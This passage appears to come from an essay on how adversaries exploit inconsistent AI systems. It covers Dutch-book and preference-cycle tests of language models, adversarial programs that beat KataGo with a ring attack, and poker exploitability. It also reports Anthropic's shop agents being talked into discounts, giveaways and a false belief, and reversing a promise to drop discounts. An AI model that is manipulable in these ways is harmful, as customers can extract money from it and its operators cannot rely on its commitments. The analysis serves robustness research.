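Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for arbitrage in the markets on 173 basketball games. Within single markets they found only seven opportunities during play, with a median duration of 3.6 seconds. They found 290 between linked markets, with a median duration of 16 seconds. For example, a team can't be more likely to win by at least two points than to win at all, but Polymarket trades the two bets separately and their prices can drift apart, mostly in the last minutes of a game. (Cheng and colleagues recorded each market only every four or five seconds, so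 they will have missed shorter opportunities.)

A trader who put up to $100 into each of the 290 opportunities would have made about $560 in total. In most cases, too few tickets were on offer to spend even $100. So although the errors that required comparing two markets were more common and lasted longer, few would have earned enough to justify much effort.

Market prices can be inconsistent even when every trader is consistent, just as a board's votes can be circular even when no director has circular preferences. Trading can also correct these prices without consistent traders, because each profitable trade moves the price, as it does with automated market makers. An AI system that kept quoting the same prices would not be corrected this way.

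## Controlled tests of AI models: probabilities and preferences

Language models are convenient to test because a researcher can question one model thousands of times in separate sessions, so that no answer affects another. The researcher can then calculate how much a bettor could have won from the answers.

### Betting against a model's forecasts

For *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a stock's previous 60 daily returns and asked for the probability of each of four outcomes the next day: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise or a large rise, where "large" means at least one standard deviation. They also asked about combinations, such as "a small move in either direction", which makes 14 events in all. They asked each question in a fresh session. The study covered 100 stock-days (one stock on one date), and its experiments produced 365,100 answers in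 total. For each set of answers, they used a linear program to find the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

In one particularly bad case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in the stock and 0.3833 to a small rise, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to a small move in either direction. A bettor can buy a third of a $1 ticket on each separate move from the model and sell it a third of a ticket on a move in either direction. Whatever the stock does, the tickets the bettor buys pay exactly as much in total as the ticket the bettor sells, so the bettor keeps a third of the 3.34-cent price difference, or about 1.1 cents.

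GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, did best, with a bettor guaranteed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked against it. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, at 19.9 cents, about a hundred times as much. The models differed far less in accuracy, so comparing them on accuracy alone would miss the very large differences in how much a bettor could win from them. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while always answering 50% would score 0.25. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

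The average guaranteed profit against GPT-OSS-120B was below one cent on 94 of the 100 stock-days, so a dealer that used its probabilities but bought for a cent less and sold for a cent more would usually have been safe from these bets. A dealer using Mistral Small 3.2's probabilities would have needed a margin of about 20 cents on a typical day, which would leave it with little business.

These errors are mostly systematic. When Andrews and Sarkar put each question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, and averaging the five improved coherence only slightly. This helps a bettor, who can expect to find the same error again later.

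Further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B changed one thing at a time. Questions that linked two stocks or two days produced larger guaranteed profits against the model, even when the number of questions stayed the same and only the logical links between them became tighter. The model became more coherent when it was given a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when it was told to do the counting itself.

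Irrelevant remarks did the most damage. The researchers added a short note from the person asking, for example that their phone battery was at 70% or that they had drunk coffee that morning. Most of the seven notes raised the guaranteed profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. In one of the two worst, the person admitted to knowing nothing about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Presumably this pulls the answers towards 70% both for an event and for its opposite, so the two add up to more than one. An adversary who can write to the model can therefore cause an inconsistency and may not need to find an existing one.

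Asking about all 14 events in a single question instead reduced the guaranteed profit almost to what rounding alone would produce. GPT-OSS-120B can apparently answer these questions coherently when given them together. Its inconsistencies come from answering each one without access to its other answers.

### Ten rules for forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had earlier used a similar measure on questions about politics, sport and other news. They tested whether forecasts followed ten specific rules instead of searching for the best combination of bets. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to one, and another is the multiplication rule that the agent with the rain tickets broke. A forecaster failed a check if its error was at least as bad as giving 50% to one party winning an election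 and 60% to the other. In Andrews and Sarkar's measure, that error is worth five cents per dollar staked.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed more than half of the checks on negation and more than half of the checks on whether it gave the same answer to a reworded question. It did better on checks where one event implied another, failing 27% on questions from forecasting sites and 18% on questions made from news articles.

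Some of the rules predicted accuracy much better than others. Violations of the multiplication rule had a correlation of 0.92 with forecasting error on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the news questions. For negation, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more badly were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The simpler rules may give weak results partly because a forecaster can satisfy several of them by answering 50% to everything.

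Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts of GPT-4o mini. Their program prompts the model with a logically related question, works out which consistent pair of probabilities an arbitrageur would bet on, and returns the corrected answer. The forecasts became more consistent on the rule used for the repair, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved.

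The correction may not make the answers satisfy even the rule it is meant to enforce. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of that. The program averages each answer with the next, so it reports about 0.55 for the original and 0.65 for the first rewording, which are still ten percentage points apart.

### Training a model against a trader

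Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training leaves some inconsistencies however large the model is. Suppose 80% of the formal texts in the training data assert a claim, 20% of the informal ones do, and the rest deny it. A model that has learned to predict this data perfectly will assign the claim a probability of 80% when the question is formal and 20% when it is informal. A bettor can then use informal wording to buy a ticket from the model that pays $1 if the claim is true. The ticket costs 20 cents, and the bettor can sell it back for 80 cents using formal wording, making 60 cents whether or not the claim is true.

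Both of the model's answers correctly describe the data. The training objective rewards predicting what a text will say next. Writing style is evidence about that, but not about whether the claim is true, at least when the person asking can choose the style freely. This is a counterexample to the idea that enough optimisation will remove exploitable flaws, because the optimisation succeeds completely and the flaw remains.

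Dragonevskiy tested four small models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, by presenting the same claim as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English. Within one format, a bettor's typical guaranteed profit was under 3 cents against every model. Between formats, bettors could make an average of 15 cents per dollar staked against the smallest model and 6 cents against the largest. The largest model was nearly coherent about capital cities, but the median guaranteed profit against it was over 40 cents on questions about which mountain is higher or which river is longer.

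The next step was to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make from it. At first, the trader's profit on negations fell by a factor of about 100, but two of the four runs collapsed into uninformative answers. In a collapse, either every probability was 50%, or the probabilities were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. A trader who only looks for sure profits can't make money from either kind of answer.

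Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewards accurate probabilities on claims whose truth is known, and repeated the training ten times:

| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Facts, trader and accuracy term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit from a claim and its negation (median, per $1) | 24 cents | 28 cents | 0.15 cents |
| Profit from one claim in two formats (mean, per $1) | 10 cents | 12 cents | 4 cents |
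| Correct answers on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs passed a stability test that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. The accuracy term without the trader reduced the profit on negations to 12 cents but did not reduce the profit between formats, so the trader seems to be responsible for the reduction between formats. Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but slightly easier to exploit.

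Some of the improvement carried over to bets the trader had never made. In a second family of models, training also protected against a new way of phrasing negation, though less fully than against the phrasing used in training. These results are more encouraging than those for GPT-4o mini, where repairs didn't reliably carry over from one rule to another.

Dragonevskiy compared this training with correcting the untrained model's answers afterwards. The correction raised the share of right answers by 8.5 percentage points for claims paired with their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points for claims asked in two formats. This drop is consistent with Dragonevskiy's theorem that removing inconsistencies always reduces the total squared error, because that error can fall while the number of wrong answers rises. For example, suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 in one format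 and 0.4 in the other. Changing both to 0.65 reduces the total squared error from 0.97 to 0.845, but both answers are now above 0.5 and therefore wrong, whereas only one was before.

A later check cast doubt on some of the low scores. Even before this training, a bettor's typical guaranteed profit against the 7-billion-parameter model was almost zero within one format, but the model was also nearly certain of almost everything. A model that answers 100% to a claim and 0% to its negation can't lose to a bettor who combines bets on the two, however little it knows. It can still lose heavily when it is certain of opposite answers in two formats, which may have happened with the mountains and rivers.

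All these results come from one researcher's work on small models, using sentences built from templates. The settings that worked at 1.5 billion parameters caused one of four runs to collapse at 7 billion. The measurements are also fragile. Dragonevskiy read each probability from the first piece of text the model would produce in reply, and in one early run a Russian answer option happened to begin with the same piece as the Russian word for "true". This inverted the answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. The experiments are decent evidence that developers can train a model to resist a particular kind of trader, but weaker evidence about what would happen with a frontier model.

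### Preferences

Most tests of preferences ask a model to choose between two options. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Utility Engineering* with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each pair several times in both orders and averaged the answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would give 25%, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers for three outcomes are cycles. A single scale of utilities also predicted the larger models' choices better than the smaller ones'.

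This is the best evidence that preferences become more coherent as models grow. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) likewise found that ten models from Meta's Llama family mostly satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in versions that Meta had trained further for chat or for following instructions, which counts slightly against the view that more training removes violations.

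However, a low rate of cycles is less reassuring when there are many outcomes. A list of 500 contains about 20.7 million sets of three, so even a rate of 0.1% would leave about 20,000 cycles, and an adversary needs only one. The adversary must also be able to supply the outcomes in that cycle. A trader might be able to offer a model a parrot, for example, but not property rights for AIs.

Averaging over the order of the options may also hide a position bias that an adversary could use. A model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent once its answers are averaged. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios and found strong position effects. When the two portfolios were identical, most of the models strongly favoured one position. Replacing the letters A and B with random labels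 made no meaningful difference.

After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that the models' preferences were almost always transitive. The lowest score was 0.857 out of 1, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and four models had perfect scores. The models did much worse on a test that added a third portfolio clearly worse than one of the original two. This addition should not change how strongly a model prefers one of the original portfolios to the other, but it did for every model, with scores from 0.12 to 0.92.

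Buchanan and Foster think these effects have little economic importance, because they change the choice only when the options are nearly equal, and with identical portfolios the choice doesn't matter. This is reasonable if nobody is trying to exploit the model. But an adversary could arrange for the options to be nearly equal, put the one it wants to sell in the favoured position, and charge a small fee for each swap. Every model passed a test of whether it rejects plainly worse portfolios. However, the researchers corrected these scores for position too, and the smallest difference in return they used was one percentage point, so the test doesn't show whether a model would refuse to pay a small fee.

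In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) challenge the idea of a single utility scale more directly. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, the populations of cities, the half-lives of atoms, and people a runaway car might kill. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. If it has one ranking with ordinary random error, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than random error could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same.

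OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model draws on several rankings, each internally consistent. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to have a ranking in which Denver is the third-largest American city and another, which it uses more often, in which Denver is 41st out of 50.

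This is like the company board, except that the directors take turns instead of voting. Suppose a model has three rankings, X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, and follows one of them at random each time. It will choose X over Y two thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X. An adversary who charges a cent per swap and repeats any offer the model refuses needs an average of 1.5 offers per swap, and so makes an average of three cents for every 4.5 offers.

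However, a model with only one ranking and some random error is also exploitable in this way. If it chooses X over Y two thirds of the time, the adversary can swap it back and forth between them and make two cents for every 4.5 offers on average. The difference between one noisy ranking and several consistent ones matters a lot for understanding what a model values, but whether somebody can take its money depends little on that difference and more on whether the model remembers that it has already paid for this swap.

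These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can break the 70% rule without its average choices forming a cycle. Also, the models Chawla and colleagues tested had at most 35 billion parameters.

### Preference reversals in newer models

Language models can show a classic human inconsistency, in which they choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports this in an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. In its example, a small business uses a model to rank two sales leads, one with an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The model recommends calling the first lead today, but in a separate session it puts a higher price on the second.

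If a model would trade on these answers, the money pump that experimenters ran on human subjects should also work on it. A model that valued the safer lead at $240 and the riskier one at $280 would lose $40 in each cycle of trades.

This may not go away as models improve. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave several families of models a large set of psychology and economics experiments designed for people. Advanced large models often answered questions about beliefs rationally, but on questions about preferences, models became more like humans as they became larger or more advanced. Since humans break the axioms in well-known ways, this trend in preferences may conflict with the one Mazeika and colleagues found. But Bini and colleagues also found that telling a model to decide rationally reduced its biases, so a developer might be able to fix some of them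 with very little effort.

### When an inconsistency changes a decision

An inconsistency can also cause harm when nobody is betting. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* studies statistical models, not chatbots, that choose which data to collect next. A model is coherent here if its current forecast equals the average of its possible forecasts after seeing the new data, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

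For a coherent model, several standard formulas for choosing data always give the same answer. Reason and colleagues compared two of these formulas on eight approximate models and found that the formulas recommended different data in between 26% and 80% of decisions. The more incoherent a model was, the more the scores from the two formulas diverged. But the loss from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate the model had been beforehand, and not on how incoherent it was. For instance, two of the models were about equally incoherent, but the loss from a disagreement was over eight times as large for one as for the other.

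In a simpler experiment, an incoherent model chose data that was worse than a random selection when it used a formula that assumed coherence. With a different formula, the same model did almost as well as an exactly coherent one. A developer who can change the formula therefore has little reason to make the model itself coherent.

Incoherent models could also predict well. Some version of TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, made the best predictions on seven of eight datasets. On all five datasets that involved sorting items into categories, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a generally less accurate method.

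### Whether anybody could collect

The profits in these studies are hypothetical. The models Andrews and Sarkar tested never agreed to buy or sell anything. On average, a bettor staking $100 would have made about 20 cents at GPT-OSS-120B's prices and about $20 at Mistral Small 3.2's. The larger profit might be worth pursuing if the bettor could repeat it, but people have little reason to let a model trade at its raw probabilities without a margin, a limit on bet size or the right to refuse bets.

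Separate sessions are realistic for some systems but not others. Anyone can open two conversations with a public chatbot and ask a different question in each. A company that let a model set prices would probably keep a record of those prices and could show it to the model. Since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions together, such a record might protect the company more than a better model would.

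In other respects, the tests may understate the danger. Researchers usually keep the wording neutral, average over the order of the options and choose their questions in advance. An adversary can use loaded wording, pick the order that helps most and adapt each question to the model's earlier answers. Andrews and Sarkar's measure cannot fall as the bettor asks about more events, so their result for 14 events is a lower limit on what somebody could extract from the same model with a longer list. They also tested the effect of irrelevant remarks only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they had picked partly because it seemed unusually coherent. Less coherent models might react more strongly.

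The models also differ in age, and a low score from an old model is weak evidence about a new one. Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024, and the newest in Buchanan and Foster's study was Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Andrews and Sarkar included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but asked them the basic set of questions only once.

A better test would give a model money and goods, let an opponent trade with it over many sessions, and count what each side had at the end. *Revealed Rationality* describes a study that comes closer to this, in which Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper (2025) constructed both Dutch books and money pumps from language models' inconsistent answers. *Revealed Rationality* also cites evidence that models comply with the axioms substantially better when they write out more reasoning before answering. An adversary might therefore do best against systems that have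 to reply quickly and with little computation.

The opponent in such a test wouldn't have to be a person or know any probability theory. In one of Dragonevskiy's experiments, the trader was a small neural network. Its inputs were the model's prices and some surface features of the sentences, such as whether they contained a negation. It had to divide its money between four sets of bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that couldn't, without labels showing which were which. The share it put on the genuine sets rose from about half at the start of training to 75% by the end.

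## Games: superhuman programs beaten by weaker opponents

Dragonevskiy's trader was a small network that learned to make money from a larger one. Researchers have trained similar adversaries in Go and poker, sometimes against programs that play better than any human. Games suit this kind of test because the rules and scoring define what an adversary can do and what counts as a loss. They also show whether being much stronger than people makes a system safe from them.

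### Beating KataGo with bad Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, released in 2019, is the strongest Go program that anybody can download. It learned by playing against itself, and it normally searches possible continuations before each move. With about 4,000 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

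Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. This adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy. It could find out which moves the copy favoured in any position, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the copy's network. It began by playing random moves against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

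The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to end the game too early. This attack failed completely against a version of KataGo with a simple rule about when it could pass, so they trained another adversary against that version. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move. Training it took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. In a typical game that KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

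More search helped KataGo only partly. With ten million search steps per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 36 of 50 games (72%).

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It won only 6.1% of its games against one other superhuman program and 3.5% against another. But people can learn its strategy and use it much more flexibly. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

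A match in July 2026 shows how unusual this is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones. According to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin lost the first game after KataGo's unexpected opening upset all the preparation. Shin then won the other two. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site, describes the deciding game as steady play for territory with little fighting, and adds that most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the match. So the best human needed two extra stones to beat KataGo with ordinary Go, while somebody who knew its weakness could give it nine and still win. (The version Shin played was presumably newer and had more training against the ring attack.)

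KataGo had been public for about three years before the attack, and many players used it as a practice partner, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses. During that time, KataGo would have seemed to fit the premise that humans can't foresee a powerful system's mistakes. Then a program found one by trial and error, and people could use it too.

### Three attempts at a defence

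Go should be an easy place to fix this kind of problem. The program is far better than humans, an opponent has few legal moves, and experts can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- Practice positions: from December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way.
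- An arms race: Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds.
- A different kind of network: they trained a new Go program using a vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's network.

| Defence | Original adversary | Newly trained adversary, against 65,536 search steps per move |
| --- | --- | --- |
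| Practice positions | Never wins | Wins 56% |
| Arms race | Rarely wins | Wins 42% |
| Vision transformer | Wins 2.5%, against 512 steps | Wins 78% |

Known attacks were easy to defend against, but none of the defences worked against an adversary that could keep training. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. Humans find these variations similar and about equally easy to avoid, but the programs seemed to learn each one separately.

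More training didn't fix the problem either. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work by the research group FAR.AI, reports that a new adversary won 27% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 65,536 steps. KataGo's developer then added positions from that adversary to the training. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, as shown in the table. They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

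The defences did increase the computing needed for attacks. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program from the arms race, won 81% of games against that program at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work. Producing that collection would be difficult, because finding attacks in the arms race took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

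The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network is unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never have to deal with positions that both misjudge.

No published defence seems to have held up since. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the 97% result, and describes a faster way to find situations that a system handles badly, without training an adversary. If methods like this work well in Go, they could help defenders build their collection, but attacks would also require fewer resources.

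### Measuring the worst case

Whether a perfect opponent could beat a system is a crude test. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that a perfect opponent would win every game against both a strong chess player with one hidden weakness and a player who always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find a winning strategy. In their experiments, a learned adversary beat a strong Go program, although the weakness took longer to find when the program searched more. A weaker system can sometimes be harder to exploit. The same method failed against the later versions of a much less impressive chess program, possibly because an adversary that never wins has nothing to learn from.

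Poker allows a finer measure, because players win and lose different amounts. A strategy's exploitability is the average amount it loses to a perfect counter-strategy, compared with what a perfect player would get:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma)=v-\min_{\tau}u(\sigma,\tau)$$

Here *σ* is the strategy, *τ* is any strategy the opponent might use, *u* is the average that *σ* wins against *τ*, and *v* is the average that a perfect player can guarantee. If the players take turns dealing, *v* is zero.

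For example, suppose somebody plays rock-paper-scissors for $1 a game and chooses rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%, gaining an average of 10 cents a game. An opponent who always chooses rock gains nothing on average. The strategy's exploitability is 10 cents a game, but only an opponent who has noticed the extra rocks will collect it. The 10 cents is an average loss, unlike the sure loss from a Dutch book.

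### Safe for a human lifetime

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of a 2015 article, describe Cepheus, a poker program that is almost unexploitable. It plays two-player Texas hold'em with bet sizes fixed by the rules. To compute its strategy, they had two copies play each other. At every decision, the method kept a running total of how much better each alternative would have done, and chose alternatives with higher totals more often. They ran 1,579 rounds, each covering the entire game, and the computation took 200 computers over two months.

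Poker players measure winnings in big blinds, the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing any cards. If the big blind is $1, a perfect opponent would win about a tenth of a cent per hand from Cepheus.

Bowling and colleagues compare this with the effect of luck. Someone who knew the perfect counter-strategy and played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands and could expect to win about $60,000. But luck would typically shift the total by about $39,000 in either direction, so the player would still have about a 6% chance of being behind at the end. They therefore call the game "essentially" solved, since nobody could reliably tell the program's strategy from an exact solution in a lifetime of play.

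The expected winnings come to about 20 cents an hour. If the available adversaries are humans, this is a measured case of unexploitability relative to them. A program that could play a million hands an hour at the same stakes would make nearly $1,000 an hour, so unexploitability here depends on who is playing and how fast.

Real opponents did much worse than the imaginary one. Over two years, visitors to a website played about 3.6 million hands against Cepheus and lost an average of 17 cents per hand. Among those who played at least 500 hands, even the top fifth lost about 9 cents per hand. By comparison, a professional hopes to win about 5 cents per hand from weaker players.

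Cepheus also played a million pairs of hands against each of several older programs. The table gives average losses per hand with a $1 big blind:

| Program | Loss to a perfect counter-strategy | Loss to Cepheus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polaris 2008 | 23.5 cents | 2.2 cents |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 44.1 cents | 1.9 cents |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 10.6 cents | 0.8 cents |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 3.7 cents | 0.9 cents |

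Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but its strategy isn't tailored to its opponent's mistakes, so it won only a fraction of what a tailored strategy could have won. Hyperborean 2009 was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008, yet it did slightly better against Cepheus. Ordinary matches are therefore a poor measure of how exploitable a program is.

Polaris narrowly won a match against professionals in 2008, although a perfect counter-strategy would have taken 23.5 cents per hand from it. Nobody could calculate how exploitable such a program was until 2011, when researchers found a faster method. Polaris's weakness was large, but its opponents in 2008 had no practical way to compute a strategy that fully exploited it.

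### Large holes in no-limit poker

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their remaining chips, so the game is far too large to solve in the same way. The best programs of the mid-2010s simplified it by treating similar hands as identical and considering only a few bet sizes. In the 2016 competition for poker programs, the top three finished within about 2 cents per hand of one another.

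Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a simple opponent to test four such programs, including two of those three. After each bet, the opponent uses the program's own betting probabilities to work out how likely the program is to hold each possible pair of cards. It then picks the most profitable action, assuming nobody will bet again. This opponent looks only one move ahead, but it won over $3 per hand from every program. A player who folded every hand would lose 75 cents per hand.

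An opponent could do much better by using bet sizes a program had not prepared for. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that tracked its cards exactly but had prepared for only a few bet sizes. Their opponent lost 54 cents per hand when it used only those sizes, but won $2.40 per hand when it could choose from 56 sizes in the last two rounds of betting.

Programs of this type weren't beating professionals. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by about 9 cents per hand. DeepStack, which did beat professionals, worked out its strategy afresh for each situation. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that it played 33 professionals over about 45,000 hands and won an average of 49 cents per hand. They also tried Lisý and Bowling's method against it, and the method lost over 35 cents per hand. A better counter-strategy may still exist, because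 the method only finds a minimum for what a program can lose. As in Go, the programs differed far more in how they stood up to a dedicated attack than their results in ordinary matches would suggest.

### Access and strength

The successful adversaries were mostly weak players with extensive access to the programs they beat. Wang and colleagues could play against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked. Lisý and Bowling could query a program for how it would bet with every hand it might hold. Someone who faces a system only in ordinary play has neither advantage, and a developer can keep some protection against such adversaries by limiting queries or changing the system regularly.

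This protection may not last, because once one person finds an attack, others can use it. In Go, others used the attack by hand, including against programs they couldn't download. An AI company that keeps its model private could likewise be vulnerable to an attack that somebody developed on a public one.

Cepheus shows that a system can be safe from every human without being perfect, but this may be hard to repeat elsewhere. Limit hold'em has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, few enough for the computation to cover them all. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, so KataGo had to generalise from the games it played. An AI system that deals with the public must also generalise from limited examples, and its opponents aren't restricted to a fixed set of legal moves.

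The comparison with money pumps is limited, because KataGo lost by misjudging a position. It never preferred losing to winning, and it didn't pay to go round in a circle. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but this cycle of results doesn't require any of the three players to have circular preferences. Somebody who knew about the attack could have charged KataGo 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it won, and kept about 96 cents per game on average. That isn't a Dutch book either, because the seller would lose a cent in the few games that KataGo wins.

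The Go results bear more directly on the premise that strong optimisation removes flaws that adversaries can exploit. KataGo trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to beat it, so it faced more adversarial pressure than most AI systems do. It still kept a flaw that let people beat it consistently, perhaps because its only opponent had the same flaw.

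## Field observations: AI agents that trade with real people

KataGo's opponents could only place stones on a board, but the customers of an AI-run shop can also plead, lie, or ask for a refund. Since 2025, two companies have let AI agents deal with such customers for real money: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run. Most of what they have published is anecdotal, but it records how people take advantage of an agent when they aren't limited to bets or legal moves.

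### Project Vend

The first trial, which Anthropic reported in June 2025, was a shop in its San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. The customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

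Claudius refused requests for harmful items, but customers talked it into issuing discount codes, which other customers then used to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. An employee had asked for a cube as a joke, and metal cubes became popular in the office. Claudius quoted prices for them without checking what they cost, and sold them for less than it paid. A large purchase of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

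Some of Claudius's mistakes gave nobody else a profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It missed a gain of up to $85, which is comparable to refusing both of Elga's bets.

Claudius's reversal on discounts is the episode that looks most like an inconsistency. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

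It is hard to build a money pump out of these discount codes, though. A customer could buy a $4 drink for $3 while the codes lasted, but a money pump also requires selling the drink back at a higher price, and Claudius didn't buy drinks back. Returning the drink for a $4 refund could have the same effect, but Anthropic doesn't report anyone trying it.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and machines were added in New York and London. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for an item, look up its past dealings with a customer, and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss mostly disappeared, and Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The checks are a small repair, because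 they show the agent the buying price when it sets the selling price and don't change its preferences.

A second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Seymour. The two agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots, so Seymour was a poor check on Claudius. KataGo may have been a poor training partner for itself for much the same reason. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which used computing time to no benefit.

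Persuasion still worked on Claudius in the second phase. During a vote on the supervisor's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a colleague's suggestion. Claudius believed it and eventually announced that the colleague was now the actual chief executive. Others tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price.

Another employee wanted to fix a price in advance for onions in January. Seymour proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents, the middle of a wholesale range of 50 to 80 cents. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the price rose, and the customer would pay the shop if it fell. At either end of the range, one side would owe the other $60. That is a fair bet between two parties who know equally little about onions and a poor one against an onion trader, however consistent the shop's probabilities are. (It would also have broken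 an American law of 1958, and Seymour cancelled the plan when somebody pointed this out.)

Anthropic says that its staff had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so part of the improvement in this phase may reflect weaker opposition. To get fresh opponents, Anthropic handed Claudius to the Wall Street Journal newsroom, where reporters tested the arrangements from both phases.

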